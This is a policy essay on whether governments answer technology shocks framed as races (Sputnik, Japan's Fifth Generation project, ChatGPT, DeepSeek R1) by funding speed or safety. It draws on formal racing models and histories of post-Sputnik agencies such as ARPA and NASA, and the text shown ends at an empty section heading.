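# When a Technology Shock Is Seen as a Race: Do Governments Build for Speed or for Safety?

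## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

A capability shock is a sudden public demonstration of technical ability that changes what governments think is possible but is not itself a disaster. The launch of the first satellite was one, but a reactor accident is not, because the harm has already happened. After a capability shock, nothing has gone wrong yet, so people can disagree about what the problem is, or whether there is one. Some governments have responded by founding agencies and funds to develop the technology faster, and others by founding bodies to test or restrain it. One explanation is that officials build for speed when they see the event as a rival's gain and for safety when they see it as a danger.

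### Four shocks

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The United States had announced its own satellite two years earlier, but NASA's *Sputnik* recounts that the American one was to carry 3.5 pounds while the Soviet one weighed 184, and that the public feared a country able to launch such a heavy satellite could also send nuclear missiles across the ocean. The historian Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, calls the resulting sense of a technological gap an illusion. It is less clear how much the launch surprised officials. Launius says in *Sputnik Moments*, a Space.com article, that security officials had expected something big, while Origins' *Soviets Launch Sputnik, 1957* says it took Eisenhower's administration by surprise.

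In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference to announce a "fifth generation" of computers, which would draw inferences from stored knowledge. Gaines wrote soon afterwards, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, that nobody had foreseen the project, that it came from an unexpected source, and that it gave artificial intelligence a standing it did not yet have in the West. The case fits the definition only loosely, because Japan had presented a plan but no machine. Gaines thought the plan was credible because of Japan's record in cars and semiconductors. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

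The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. Staff bet on how many users it would have after a week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). A million people signed up within five days. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

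In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a surprisingly low reported cost. Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025) explains that the developers said they had used far less computing power than their competitors, and that they relied largely on less advanced chips because American export controls kept the best ones from them. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in one day. The best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, covers only the training of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, and RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* points out that hardware, labour and experiments cost a good deal more.

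### One event, two accounts

A rivalry frame is an account of a shock in which the problem is a competitor that is ahead or catching up. In a danger frame, the problem is the harm the technology could do, whoever owns it.

The word "frame" comes from research on communication. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing something as selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. This typically involves defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and proposing a remedy, though a text need not contain all four. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, in which the problem was a civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

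DeepSeek's release was described in both ways within two weeks. On 27 January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry (Nolan, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, 2025). Ten days later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed the release in Paris while presenting an international report on AI safety (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). In an interview with the VinFuture Prize, he also worried that people could misuse models that anyone can download.

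| | Trump's account | Bengio's account |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A Chinese company may build AI faster and more cheaply than American ones | Developers race and neglect safety; terrorists can misuse cheap, open models |
| Cause | American companies spend billions and have lost focus (implied) | Competition, open distribution, and very little spending on safety research |
| Judgement | A warning for American industry, though cheaper AI is in itself "a positive" | Bad for safety, and everyone could be a victim |
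| Remedy | Compete to win, and find the same cheaper method | Heavier international regulation and more safety research |

Trump and Bengio both talked about a race, but Trump worried that America might lose it, while Bengio worried that there was a race at all. Counting how often officials say "race" would therefore wrongly group Bengio with Trump. A better test is whether the speaker would still be worried if his own country owned the technology. The missile fear of 1957 was a fear of physical destruction, but it belongs to the rivalry frame under this test because Americans were frightened that the Soviet Union had the rocket.

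Some officials adopt neither frame, at least in public. Eisenhower called Sputnik "one small ball in the air", though Origins adds that his officials were deeply disturbed in private. Both frames can also apply to the same shock. Lawfare noted that ChatGPT drew enormous investment and also made policymakers aware of possible harms, from disinformation to biological weapons. For most shocks, then, it is useful to establish which frame prevailed among the decision-makers.

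### Three versions of the claim

An acceleration body is an agency, programme or fund whose main task is to develop or spread a technology faster. A safety body is an agency, rule or agreement whose main task is to test, limit or oversee a technology, or prevent accidents with it. A mixed body has both tasks, or has moved from one to the other.

In its weakest form, the claim is that rivalry frames and acceleration bodies tend to occur together. The test is whether governments found acceleration bodies more often after rivalry-framed shocks than after danger-framed ones. If they founded them after every shock, every rivalry-framed shock would be followed by one, but the frame would explain nothing. Four shocks are too few to settle this, but several governments reacted to each, so each government's reaction can count as a case.

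In Entman's scheme, a frame can include a remedy, so a researcher who classes a speech as "rivalry" because the speaker called for a big research programme has built the conclusion into the measurement. It is safer to classify the speech by the problem and cause the speaker names, and to use documents written before the decision.

A bolder version of the claim is that rivalry frames cause governments to build acceleration bodies. There is good evidence that framing can change choices. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. Seventy-two percent preferred the certain programme when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die. However, the subjects were individuals who saw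 one description of an imaginary disease, whereas a cabinet hears several descriptions of a real event from people who disagree. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anybody.

For governments, the causal version of the claim requires evidence that officials saw the shock as a rival's gain before they settled on the programme, and that governments that saw the same shock differently built different things. The second is hard to test within one country. Of the four shocks, only ChatGPT came from an American company, so in Washington the effect of the frame is hard to separate from the effect of the inventor's nationality. London, Brussels and Beijing are more informative because ChatGPT was foreign there as well.

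The causation could also run backwards, if people who already want a programme choose the frame most likely to get it funded. The computer scientist John McCarthy described something close to this in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), where he observed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments, in language suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. If the scientists already wanted the programmes, the rivalry frame may have helped get them funded without being the reason anyone wanted them.

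The boldest version of the claim is that seeing a technology as a race also stops governments from creating safety bodies or leads them to weaken existing ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the underlying belief, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that many policymakers worldwide have embraced it since 2022, and quotes Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also cites a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which proponents said was needed to avoid losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

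These examples show that politicians made the argument, but not that it changed what governments did. The failed ban shows that politicians can make the argument without changing policy. Abiri's account also fits poorly with the dates, since governments began founding AI safety institutes in 2023, when he says the Regulation Sacrifice was already spreading. Supporting the boldest version of the claim would require a case in which, partly because of rivalry, an existing safety body lost powers or money, or a seriously proposed one was never founded. A country that has no safety body because nobody ever suggested one is not evidence either way.

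The first two versions could be true even if this one is false, because a government that sees a race can fund research heavily and still pay for inspectors.

### Rules for judging a case

The same six questions apply to every case.

1. What did the government create? Laws, agencies, funds, programmes and signed agreements count. Speeches do not, and neither does private investment. Trump backed the $500 billion Stargate project in January 2025, but OpenAI and SoftBank lead it, so it is not an acceleration body in the sense used here.

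2. What is its legal task? The statute, charter or founding order matters more than the title, which politicians can change cheaply.

3. What budget or powers does it have? An acceleration body works mainly by spending, so its budget is a fair measure of it. A safety body can be cheap and strong, if it can block a product, or expensive and weak, if it can only ask for cooperation.

4. Had anyone planned it before the shock? The American satellite programme of 1955 cannot be a response to Sputnik. Explorer 1, the first American satellite to reach orbit, is less clear-cut, because the Army revived a plan that the government had earlier left unapproved. In such cases the shock explains the timing and the money better than it explains the idea.

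5. What reason did the founders give at the time? This is the most direct evidence about frames, and it needs some suspicion. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who led the hearings after Sputnik, was by Launius's account genuinely alarmed, and he also saw an opportunity to damage the Republicans.

6. How long after the shock does one look? Two years is the longest period that allows a comparison of all four, since DeepSeek's release is not quite two years old in December 2026. A short window probably favours speed, because governments can often release money sooner than they can pass a law. Later changes therefore deserve a record of their own, apart from the first response.

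### A body that does both

The American AI testing agency shows how much classification can matter. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, he said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the agency asked outside experts to help deliver the administration's AI Action Plan, a programme for winning the AI race. Going by its name and its founder's reasons, CAISI is an acceleration body.

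Judged by its tasks, however, the centre is still a safety body. It was to develop voluntary security standards, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate AI systems for capabilities that might threaten national security. NIST later announced that the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before deployment. These agreements extended its testing to more companies, and such pre-release testing is among the clearest examples of safety work in this field.

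All those agreements are voluntary. By November 2026 the agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press found that it was a tiny division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House had also asked the agency's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

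Whether CAISI supports the claim depends on how it is classified. If it is an acceleration body, then an administration preoccupied with China replaced a safety institute with a promoter of industry, which would be the best example for the strongest version of the claim. But the administration also kept the testing and extended it to more companies, so if CAISI is a safety body, it counts against the claim. The result also depends on when the observation period ends, because two years after ChatGPT's release the institute was still plainly a safety body.

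"Mixed body" is the most accurate label, since the agency has both tasks and has moved between them. Its founding in 2023 then counts as part of the response to ChatGPT. The 2025 change is a separate event, in which the agency's stated purpose moved towards speed while its testing continued. Linking that change to DeepSeek requires separate evidence, because a new president had taken office a week before the markets fell, which could also explain the change.

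## Why would seeing a shock as a race favour speed over safety?

When officials see a rival gain, they worry about their relative position, and going faster looks like the way to improve it. Safety work takes time and money, so it begins to look like a concession. Companies and agencies that would benefit from speed already have proposals, and officials in a hurry take up what is available. New money and authority therefore go to bodies meant to speed up development. This argument depends most on the claim that safety slows a country down, and even critics of racing disagree about whether it does.

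### From a rival's gain to a new agency

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the concern with relative position as a formula. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people.) A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure by definition. The paper's justification is that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, whereas losing control of AI is a future one. But the formula has no separate term for safety, so the conclusion that countries will neglect safety is close to an assumption. Real governments would also lose from an accident. To favour speed, they must also think that the lead matters a great deal. Katzke and Futerman point out in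 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state has no motive to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, unless it knows that the technology could bring a decisive military advantage.

Speeding up is an obvious response for a government that is behind or fears being behind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). But a country can also improve its relative position by slowing its rival, which is one purpose of American export controls on chips, or by making better use of what it already has. In *Regulate or Compete?*, an article written when China's rules on generative AI were still a draft, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks stressed that technological power also depends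 on having enough engineers to spread inventions through the economy. The US government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race, either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

A government that sees a race can then come to treat safety measures as an advantage for its rival. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that America should out-innovate China and not burden its developers with European-style regulation. Whether he was right depends on the safety measure, since a week of testing before release delays developers far less than a year's wait for a licence. Safety can also help a technology to spread. Navigating AI Risks cites the Fukushima accident, where the plant's operator had failed to meet basic safety requirements and the public backlash devastated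 Japan's nuclear industry. Some safety knowledge is worth sharing with a rival even without getting anything in return. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal.

A race might even give governments a reason to fund safety. Chatham House (2023), a London institute for international affairs, warned that an aggressive race posture could lead states to side-step ethical principles, or to treat AI ethics merely as a means of getting ahead. These two risks have very different implications here, because a state that treats ethics as a means of getting ahead might still set up a safety body.

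The argument also depends on someone having a plan ready. When the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry. Abiri treats these submissions as lobbying for deregulation in the language of national security. But AI companies also asked for some oversight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, a task that a safety body could take on. Safety researchers can also prepare plans, and whether they have them ready when a shock arrives may matter as much as what industry wants.

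Even if officials adopt the plan for speed, safety need not lose funding, because a team of testers costs far less than the computing facilities for the most advanced models. Legal authority is harder to divide, because a regulator that can block a product can directly delay what the acceleration body is trying to speed up. A rivalry frame should therefore weaken binding rules more than testing agencies. China's interim rules on generative AI partly fit this expectation. The final version of July 2023 dropped the draft's requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance, but kept security assessments and strict control of content. Abiri thinks the race contributed to the change, though he admits that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and the evidence is circumstantial.

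### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of how competition lowers safety. It models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is random and equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

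The capability range, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains little by cutting precautions when µ is large, because the teams differ widely in skill. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, so whoever takes the most risk wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins safely. If e is 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

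Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. The n teams then have no reason to behave differently, so all of them choose the same safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. The equilibrium is the point at which no team would benefit from cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Each win taken from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and a working AI is worth e more in the team's own hands. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ.
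- The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = µ / (n × e)

or full safety, s = 1, when the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With two teams and a capability range of 0.5, an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.5/(2 × 0.5) = 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. An enmity of 1 gives 0.5/(2 × 1) = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. It rises only because the teams mind losing more, since the technology is no more dangerous and the teams are no less skilled. If both started at a safety of 0.5 with an enmity of 1, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would add 0.01 to its expected payoff by being more likely to win and lose only 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so both would keep cutting until they reached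 0.25. More competitors have a similar effect, and five teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety of only 0.2.

Enmity depends on the danger frame as well as the rivalry frame. Armstrong and colleagues set a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against the team's own success. Suppose officials value their own country's success at 100, the rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 0.5. If they come to believe that a disaster would be far worse, say −100, enmity falls to 50/200, or 0.25, and in the two-team example they choose full safety. If they instead come to see the rival's success as worthless, enmity rises to 1. On this reading, officials can believe in both the race and the danger, and their choice depends on how bad they think defeat would be compared with disaster.

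### When the rival's ability becomes known

A capability shock is news about what somebody can do, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such news can make a race more dangerous. In another version of the model, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety slightly below s minus the lead, and its AI would then work with roughly that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s is no more than the lead divided by e. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.5 if its lead is 0.25, but only as high as 0.1 if its lead is 0.05.

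There is also an intermediate version in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams and a range of 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own | 78% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% |

More knowledge does not always make the race more dangerous, despite the conclusion in the paper's abstract. Its later discussion shows that complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but that when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Governments before a shock probably resemble the teams that know only their own capability, although Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 effectively did not know even that,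 because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The effect of a shock in this model therefore depends on what it reveals about the rival's position. A leader with a capability of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety of about 0.27 if it knew only its own capability. If it learns that the rival is 0.05 behind, its safety falls to 0.1, but if the rival is 0.25 behind, it rises to 0.5. DeepSeek's release showed a rival close behind, so the model suggests that it would lower safety. Sputnik fits less well because it made Americans think they were behind, and in the model a team that is far behind has no reason to cut its precautions to catch up.

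Keeping capabilities secret would not necessarily help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents another formal model, in which AI companies can agree to pace their development, but each sees what its rival has built internally only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival responds, and the harder the agreement is to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust. Public news of a rival's capabilities could therefore intensify a race when there is no agreement, but make an agreement easier to enforce once one exists.

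### From teams to governments

A team in the model can be safer only by lowering its score, but a government can fund speed and safety together. Governments also usually set rules and budgets for the companies that build AI, rather than building it themselves. Many of these companies compete mainly with others in the same country, so a rule that binds them all slows each one down without putting any at a disadvantage at home. No team in the model can impose such a rule.

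Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team has the same fixed enmity towards its rivals. But people within a government disagree about how much the rival matters, and elections change who decides. To test the case for racing on its own terms, Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume that states are rational and well informed. It would be risky to assume the same about a cabinet in the weeks after a shock.

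Another difference is that the model has a single finish line and counts only the winner's safety. A country that loses the race still has to deal with accidents in its own laboratories and with foreign AI models that its citizens download. A shock may also change how near officials think the finish line is, which the model does not cover. Han and colleagues, in *To regulate or not* (2019), found that the time needed to reach supremacy is crucial in a race, alongside the risk of setbacks and the risk of punishment for unsafe behaviour, which governments can influence directly.

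Later models close only some of these gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) still assumes two identical players who learn to make AI safe at a fixed rate, so a government in that model could not speed up the learning by founding a safety institute. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) is about states. It draws on the observation that errors are most likely just after a new capability arrives, and argues that intense security competition can push states to deploy a technology before that period ends. This is a plausible explanation of how rivalry leads to accidents, but it does not explain which agencies states create. The models support the narrower claim that competitors accept more risk when they care more about losing. The historical cases are needed to judge whether officials respond by weakening a safety body.

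### Abiri's three tests

The Regulation Sacrifice, as Abiri calls it, is in effect a bet that a country can win the race first and fix the resulting problems later. He argues that the bet makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows development enough to matter, and winning adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

Abiri argues that a lead would not last, citing Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks the gap narrowed because AI spreads quickly as costs fall, developers publish their models, and researchers take their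 expertise to new employers. His figures stop a few weeks after the release of R1, so they cannot show whether the gap stayed small. They also provide little evidence about military uses. More importantly, a short lead might be enough. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, so he still needs to show that a brief lead is not worth having.

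Abiri collects examples from other industries to address whether regulation slows companies down. The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new products, and cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. These are good examples of better regulation, but they compare one form of regulation with another, so they do not show that a regulated company is as fast as an unregulated one.

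Abiri's evidence from China is mixed. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months during a security assessment, so Chinese developers do face rules. But this also suggests that rules can slow a developer by six months, a long time if leads last only a year or two. Abiri replies that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. He also grants that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with a disproportionate burden on small banks. The evidence supports the claim that the trade-off is illusory less well than it supports his more modest conclusion that the design of regulation matters a great deal.

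Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung oppose racing as firmly as Abiri does, but they disagree with Abiri on this point. They write that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. If they are right, the case against racing has to show that safety is worth the extra time and effort.

The remaining assumption is that winning makes a country more secure, which Abiri examines over three periods. In the near term, he expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks, and argues that the main defences, such as labels that record where an image came from and legal liability for platforms, need regulation to work. Over the next few years, he fears that AI will help more people make biological weapons. Further off, he worries about AGI that nobody can recall or correct after its release, so any safeguards have to come first. This last point is the most persuasive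 argument against leaving safety until later, because such a mistake might be impossible to fix, but it also depends on the most uncertain of the three forecasts.

Even if Abiri is right about everything, governments may still follow the Regulation Sacrifice, because he has shown only that it is a bad policy. A false belief can lead a government to found an agency as easily as a true one can. He argues that the belief persists because companies profit from it and because people tend to see competition as more zero-sum than it is.

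### Does a lead make safety affordable?

Some people who take the danger seriously conclude that their country should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and use part of the lead to get safety right. The race model partly supports this, because the leader's safety in the model equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a bigger lead allows more safety. A harsher version of the argument is that if careful countries slow down, a careless one may win, and their precautions will have protected nobody. Rendall and colleagues accept this worry. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and they think that those who abandon safety may well build AGI first.

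Rendall and colleagues reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion. It rests on the assumptions that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, that America, having won, could persuade or force China to accept a safety regime, and that an American monopoly would not fall into the hands of a would-be dictator at home. Their most important objection here is that a leader has to choose to use its lead for safety. In the model, the leading team does so automatically once the second team has no reason to overtake it. A government that has spent years telling voters that every month counts may find it hard to announce a pause, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would want to.

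Abiri replies that careless developers do not need to win the race, because they can copy the winner. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and others soon built their own versions. If a rival can steal the finished system, finishing first without good security achieves very little. This is a strong argument for protecting models from theft, which a government intent on winning should want anyway, but a weaker one for regulation that does not help keep a model secret, such as disclosure rules.

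Navigating AI Risks treated the American lead as a reason to regulate at once, the opposite of Aschenbrenner's use of it. It judged the lead over China large enough for the United States to set up guardrails even if they stifled some innovation. At the time, Chinese alternatives to ChatGPT were clearly worse. But if safety measures are justified by a lead, news that the lead has shrunk makes them look harder to justify just when officials are most alarmed. After DeepSeek, anyone who had defended regulation because America was far ahead needed a different argument.

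### Talking about a race and being in one

A race could also begin because people believe that it already has. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the story of an AI race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They wrote well before ChatGPT, when the main evidence of a race was companies' competition for scarce researchers and national plans such as China's. In a collection of essays from the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026), contributors warned that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself and narrow political choices, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

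Rendall and colleagues, who develop this concern most fully, describe three dangers for a country that races to AGI: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, or everybody might lose control of the technology. A race could lead to war because AI speeds up military decisions and makes the balance of power hard to judge, and because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to attack first. It could lead to a loss of control because it shortens the time for safety research, takes money from it and makes cooperation harder. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That may make a preventive war less likely, but it also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control. This may help to explain why the idea of a race can prevail so easily,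 since officials already know what it means to fall behind a hostile power but have never seen anyone lose control of a superintelligence.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach it before the Americans. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a serious secret programme would be designed to stay hidden. But if China is not racing, American officials who build for speed because they believe it is could give it a reason to start.

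## What did the United States build after Sputnik?

By the end of 1958 the United States had set up a military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large programme of federal aid to education. All three were partly a response to Sputnik and were meant to keep the country from falling behind. The United States had also stopped testing nuclear weapons, and some of the scientists whom Eisenhower brought into the White House because of Sputnik helped bring about the halt. This suggests that Sputnik's effects went beyond efforts to catch up.

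### A president who saw no race

Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters in *The President's News Conference* (1957) that the American satellite had never been in a race. Scientists had proposed it in 1955 as research for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme. Its approved cost had since grown from $22 million to $110 million, but nobody had asked for money to speed it up. Military missiles, unlike the satellite, had top priority. He granted that the Soviet Union might have gained a psychological advantage, but said Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions about security by "one iota".

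Others in his administration had seen a race much earlier. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, told the National Security Council that the country must not lose the race to launch a satellite, because its prestige was at stake. A year before the launch, Eisenhower received an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would be able to orbit a satellite after November 1957. The launch therefore surprised the White House less than the reaction to it did. According to NASA, the furor took several days to build, while opinion-makers struggled to work out what Sputnik meant for national security.

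Eisenhower had reasons to stay calm that he could not share publicly. U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*. He knew from the photographs that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead in intercontinental missiles and had not prepared to deploy them. He also hoped to replace the planes with spy satellites, which would have to pass over other countries. Sputnik had just done so without any government protesting, and on 8 October people at the White House were already saying that the Russians had unintentionally done America "a good turn".

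Congress mostly treated Sputnik as part of a contest with the Soviet Union. Senator Stuart Symington blamed the president's thrift for growing Soviet superiority in missiles and called for an inquiry by the Armed Services Committee. Lyndon Johnson arranged for his own subcommittee to hold the hearings instead, and opened them on 25 November. In January 1958 he told fellow Democrats that the winners of the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Both senators were leading candidates for their party's presidential nomination in 1960.

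A report that Eisenhower had commissioned added to the pressure. In April 1957 he had asked a panel known as the Gaither Committee to study a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. The committee went well beyond that task, and in November it warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to strike when America's bombers were almost completely vulnerable. It recommended an initial force of 600 intercontinental missiles instead of 80, and its most urgent measures would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. The findings leaked to the *Washington Post* in December, and Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". The committee had assumed a Soviet lead that the U-2 photographs did not support. The historian David Snead adds that it never evaluated how likely the Soviet Union was to risk an attack.

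Historians have mostly sided with Eisenhower on policy. Robert Divine concluded in *The Sputnik Challenge* that Eisenhower's restraint had proved wise, though he had failed to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski doubts that most Americans panicked. He attributes the crisis to politicians and the news media, and notes that the defence industry and scientists saw a chance to get more government money.

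Eisenhower partly gave way to his critics. On 7 November he told the nation that it could fall behind in the years ahead unless it acted, and the defence budget rose by about $2 billion as a result of Sputnik, the Gaither report and the talk of a gap. He still refused to match each Soviet launch, but he had accepted a longer contest in science and weapons. Eisenhower, the most important decision-maker, thus framed the rivalry more mildly than his critics did and spent less than they wanted. This is some evidence that the framing affected how much the government built, although his dislike of deficits would also have led him to spend less.

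### Three bodies for catching up

| | Founded | Main task | Money | Before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 7 February 1958 | Advanced military research, at first mostly on space | About $500 million in its first full budget year | A congressional subcommittee had proposed a central defence research programme in 1954 |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Law of July 1958; opened on 1 October | Civilian space flight and aeronautics | Took over an agency with a budget of about $100 million a year | That agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, dated from 1915 |
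| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | Student loans, fellowships, and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages | Close to $1 billion over four years | The administration had already decided to emphasise science and mathematics |

Much of this programme predated Sputnik. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate hearing in June 1956 that the arms race was largely a race in military technology. He and the scientists he spoke for wanted more basic research, more trained engineers and a larger voice in government, and Eisenhower took up nearly all of their ideas after the launch. American spending on missiles had also been growing before Sputnik, rising from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

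ARPA, now called DARPA, is the clearest case of an institution created because of Sputnik. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, announced in November 1957 that he wanted a single manager for space and missile defence, and ARPA was established less than three months later. It was meant partly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing with one another. People had complained about this rivalry for years, and the subcommittee's 1954 proposal had led nowhere, so the launch explains why McElroy could act when he did. Most of ARPA's space projects went to NASA and the armed services within about two years, and its budget fell to just over $200 million.

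NASA began when Eisenhower asked his science advisers what the country should do in space and who should be in charge. They recommended a new civilian agency built on the existing aeronautics committee, and presented their plans to the National Security Council on 6 March 1958. The law that followed dedicated American activities in space to peaceful purposes and also aimed to preserve the country's role as a leader. NASA was still an acceleration body, since its job was to develop the technology and it had no power to restrain anyone else's. Without Sputnik, the United States would probably still have had some kind of civilian space programme, but probably not a new agency within a year.

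The education act owes less to the launch. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to science and mathematics before the launch because their plan to pay for new classrooms had stalled. Amendments on racial desegregation had complicated earlier bills, and the crisis over school integration in Little Rock, Arkansas, made another attempt look hopeless. Sputnik gave the new plan a justification that Congress would accept. By the time Eisenhower sent it to Congress in January 1958, his main concern was to keep legislators from going much further.

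### The scientists' other task

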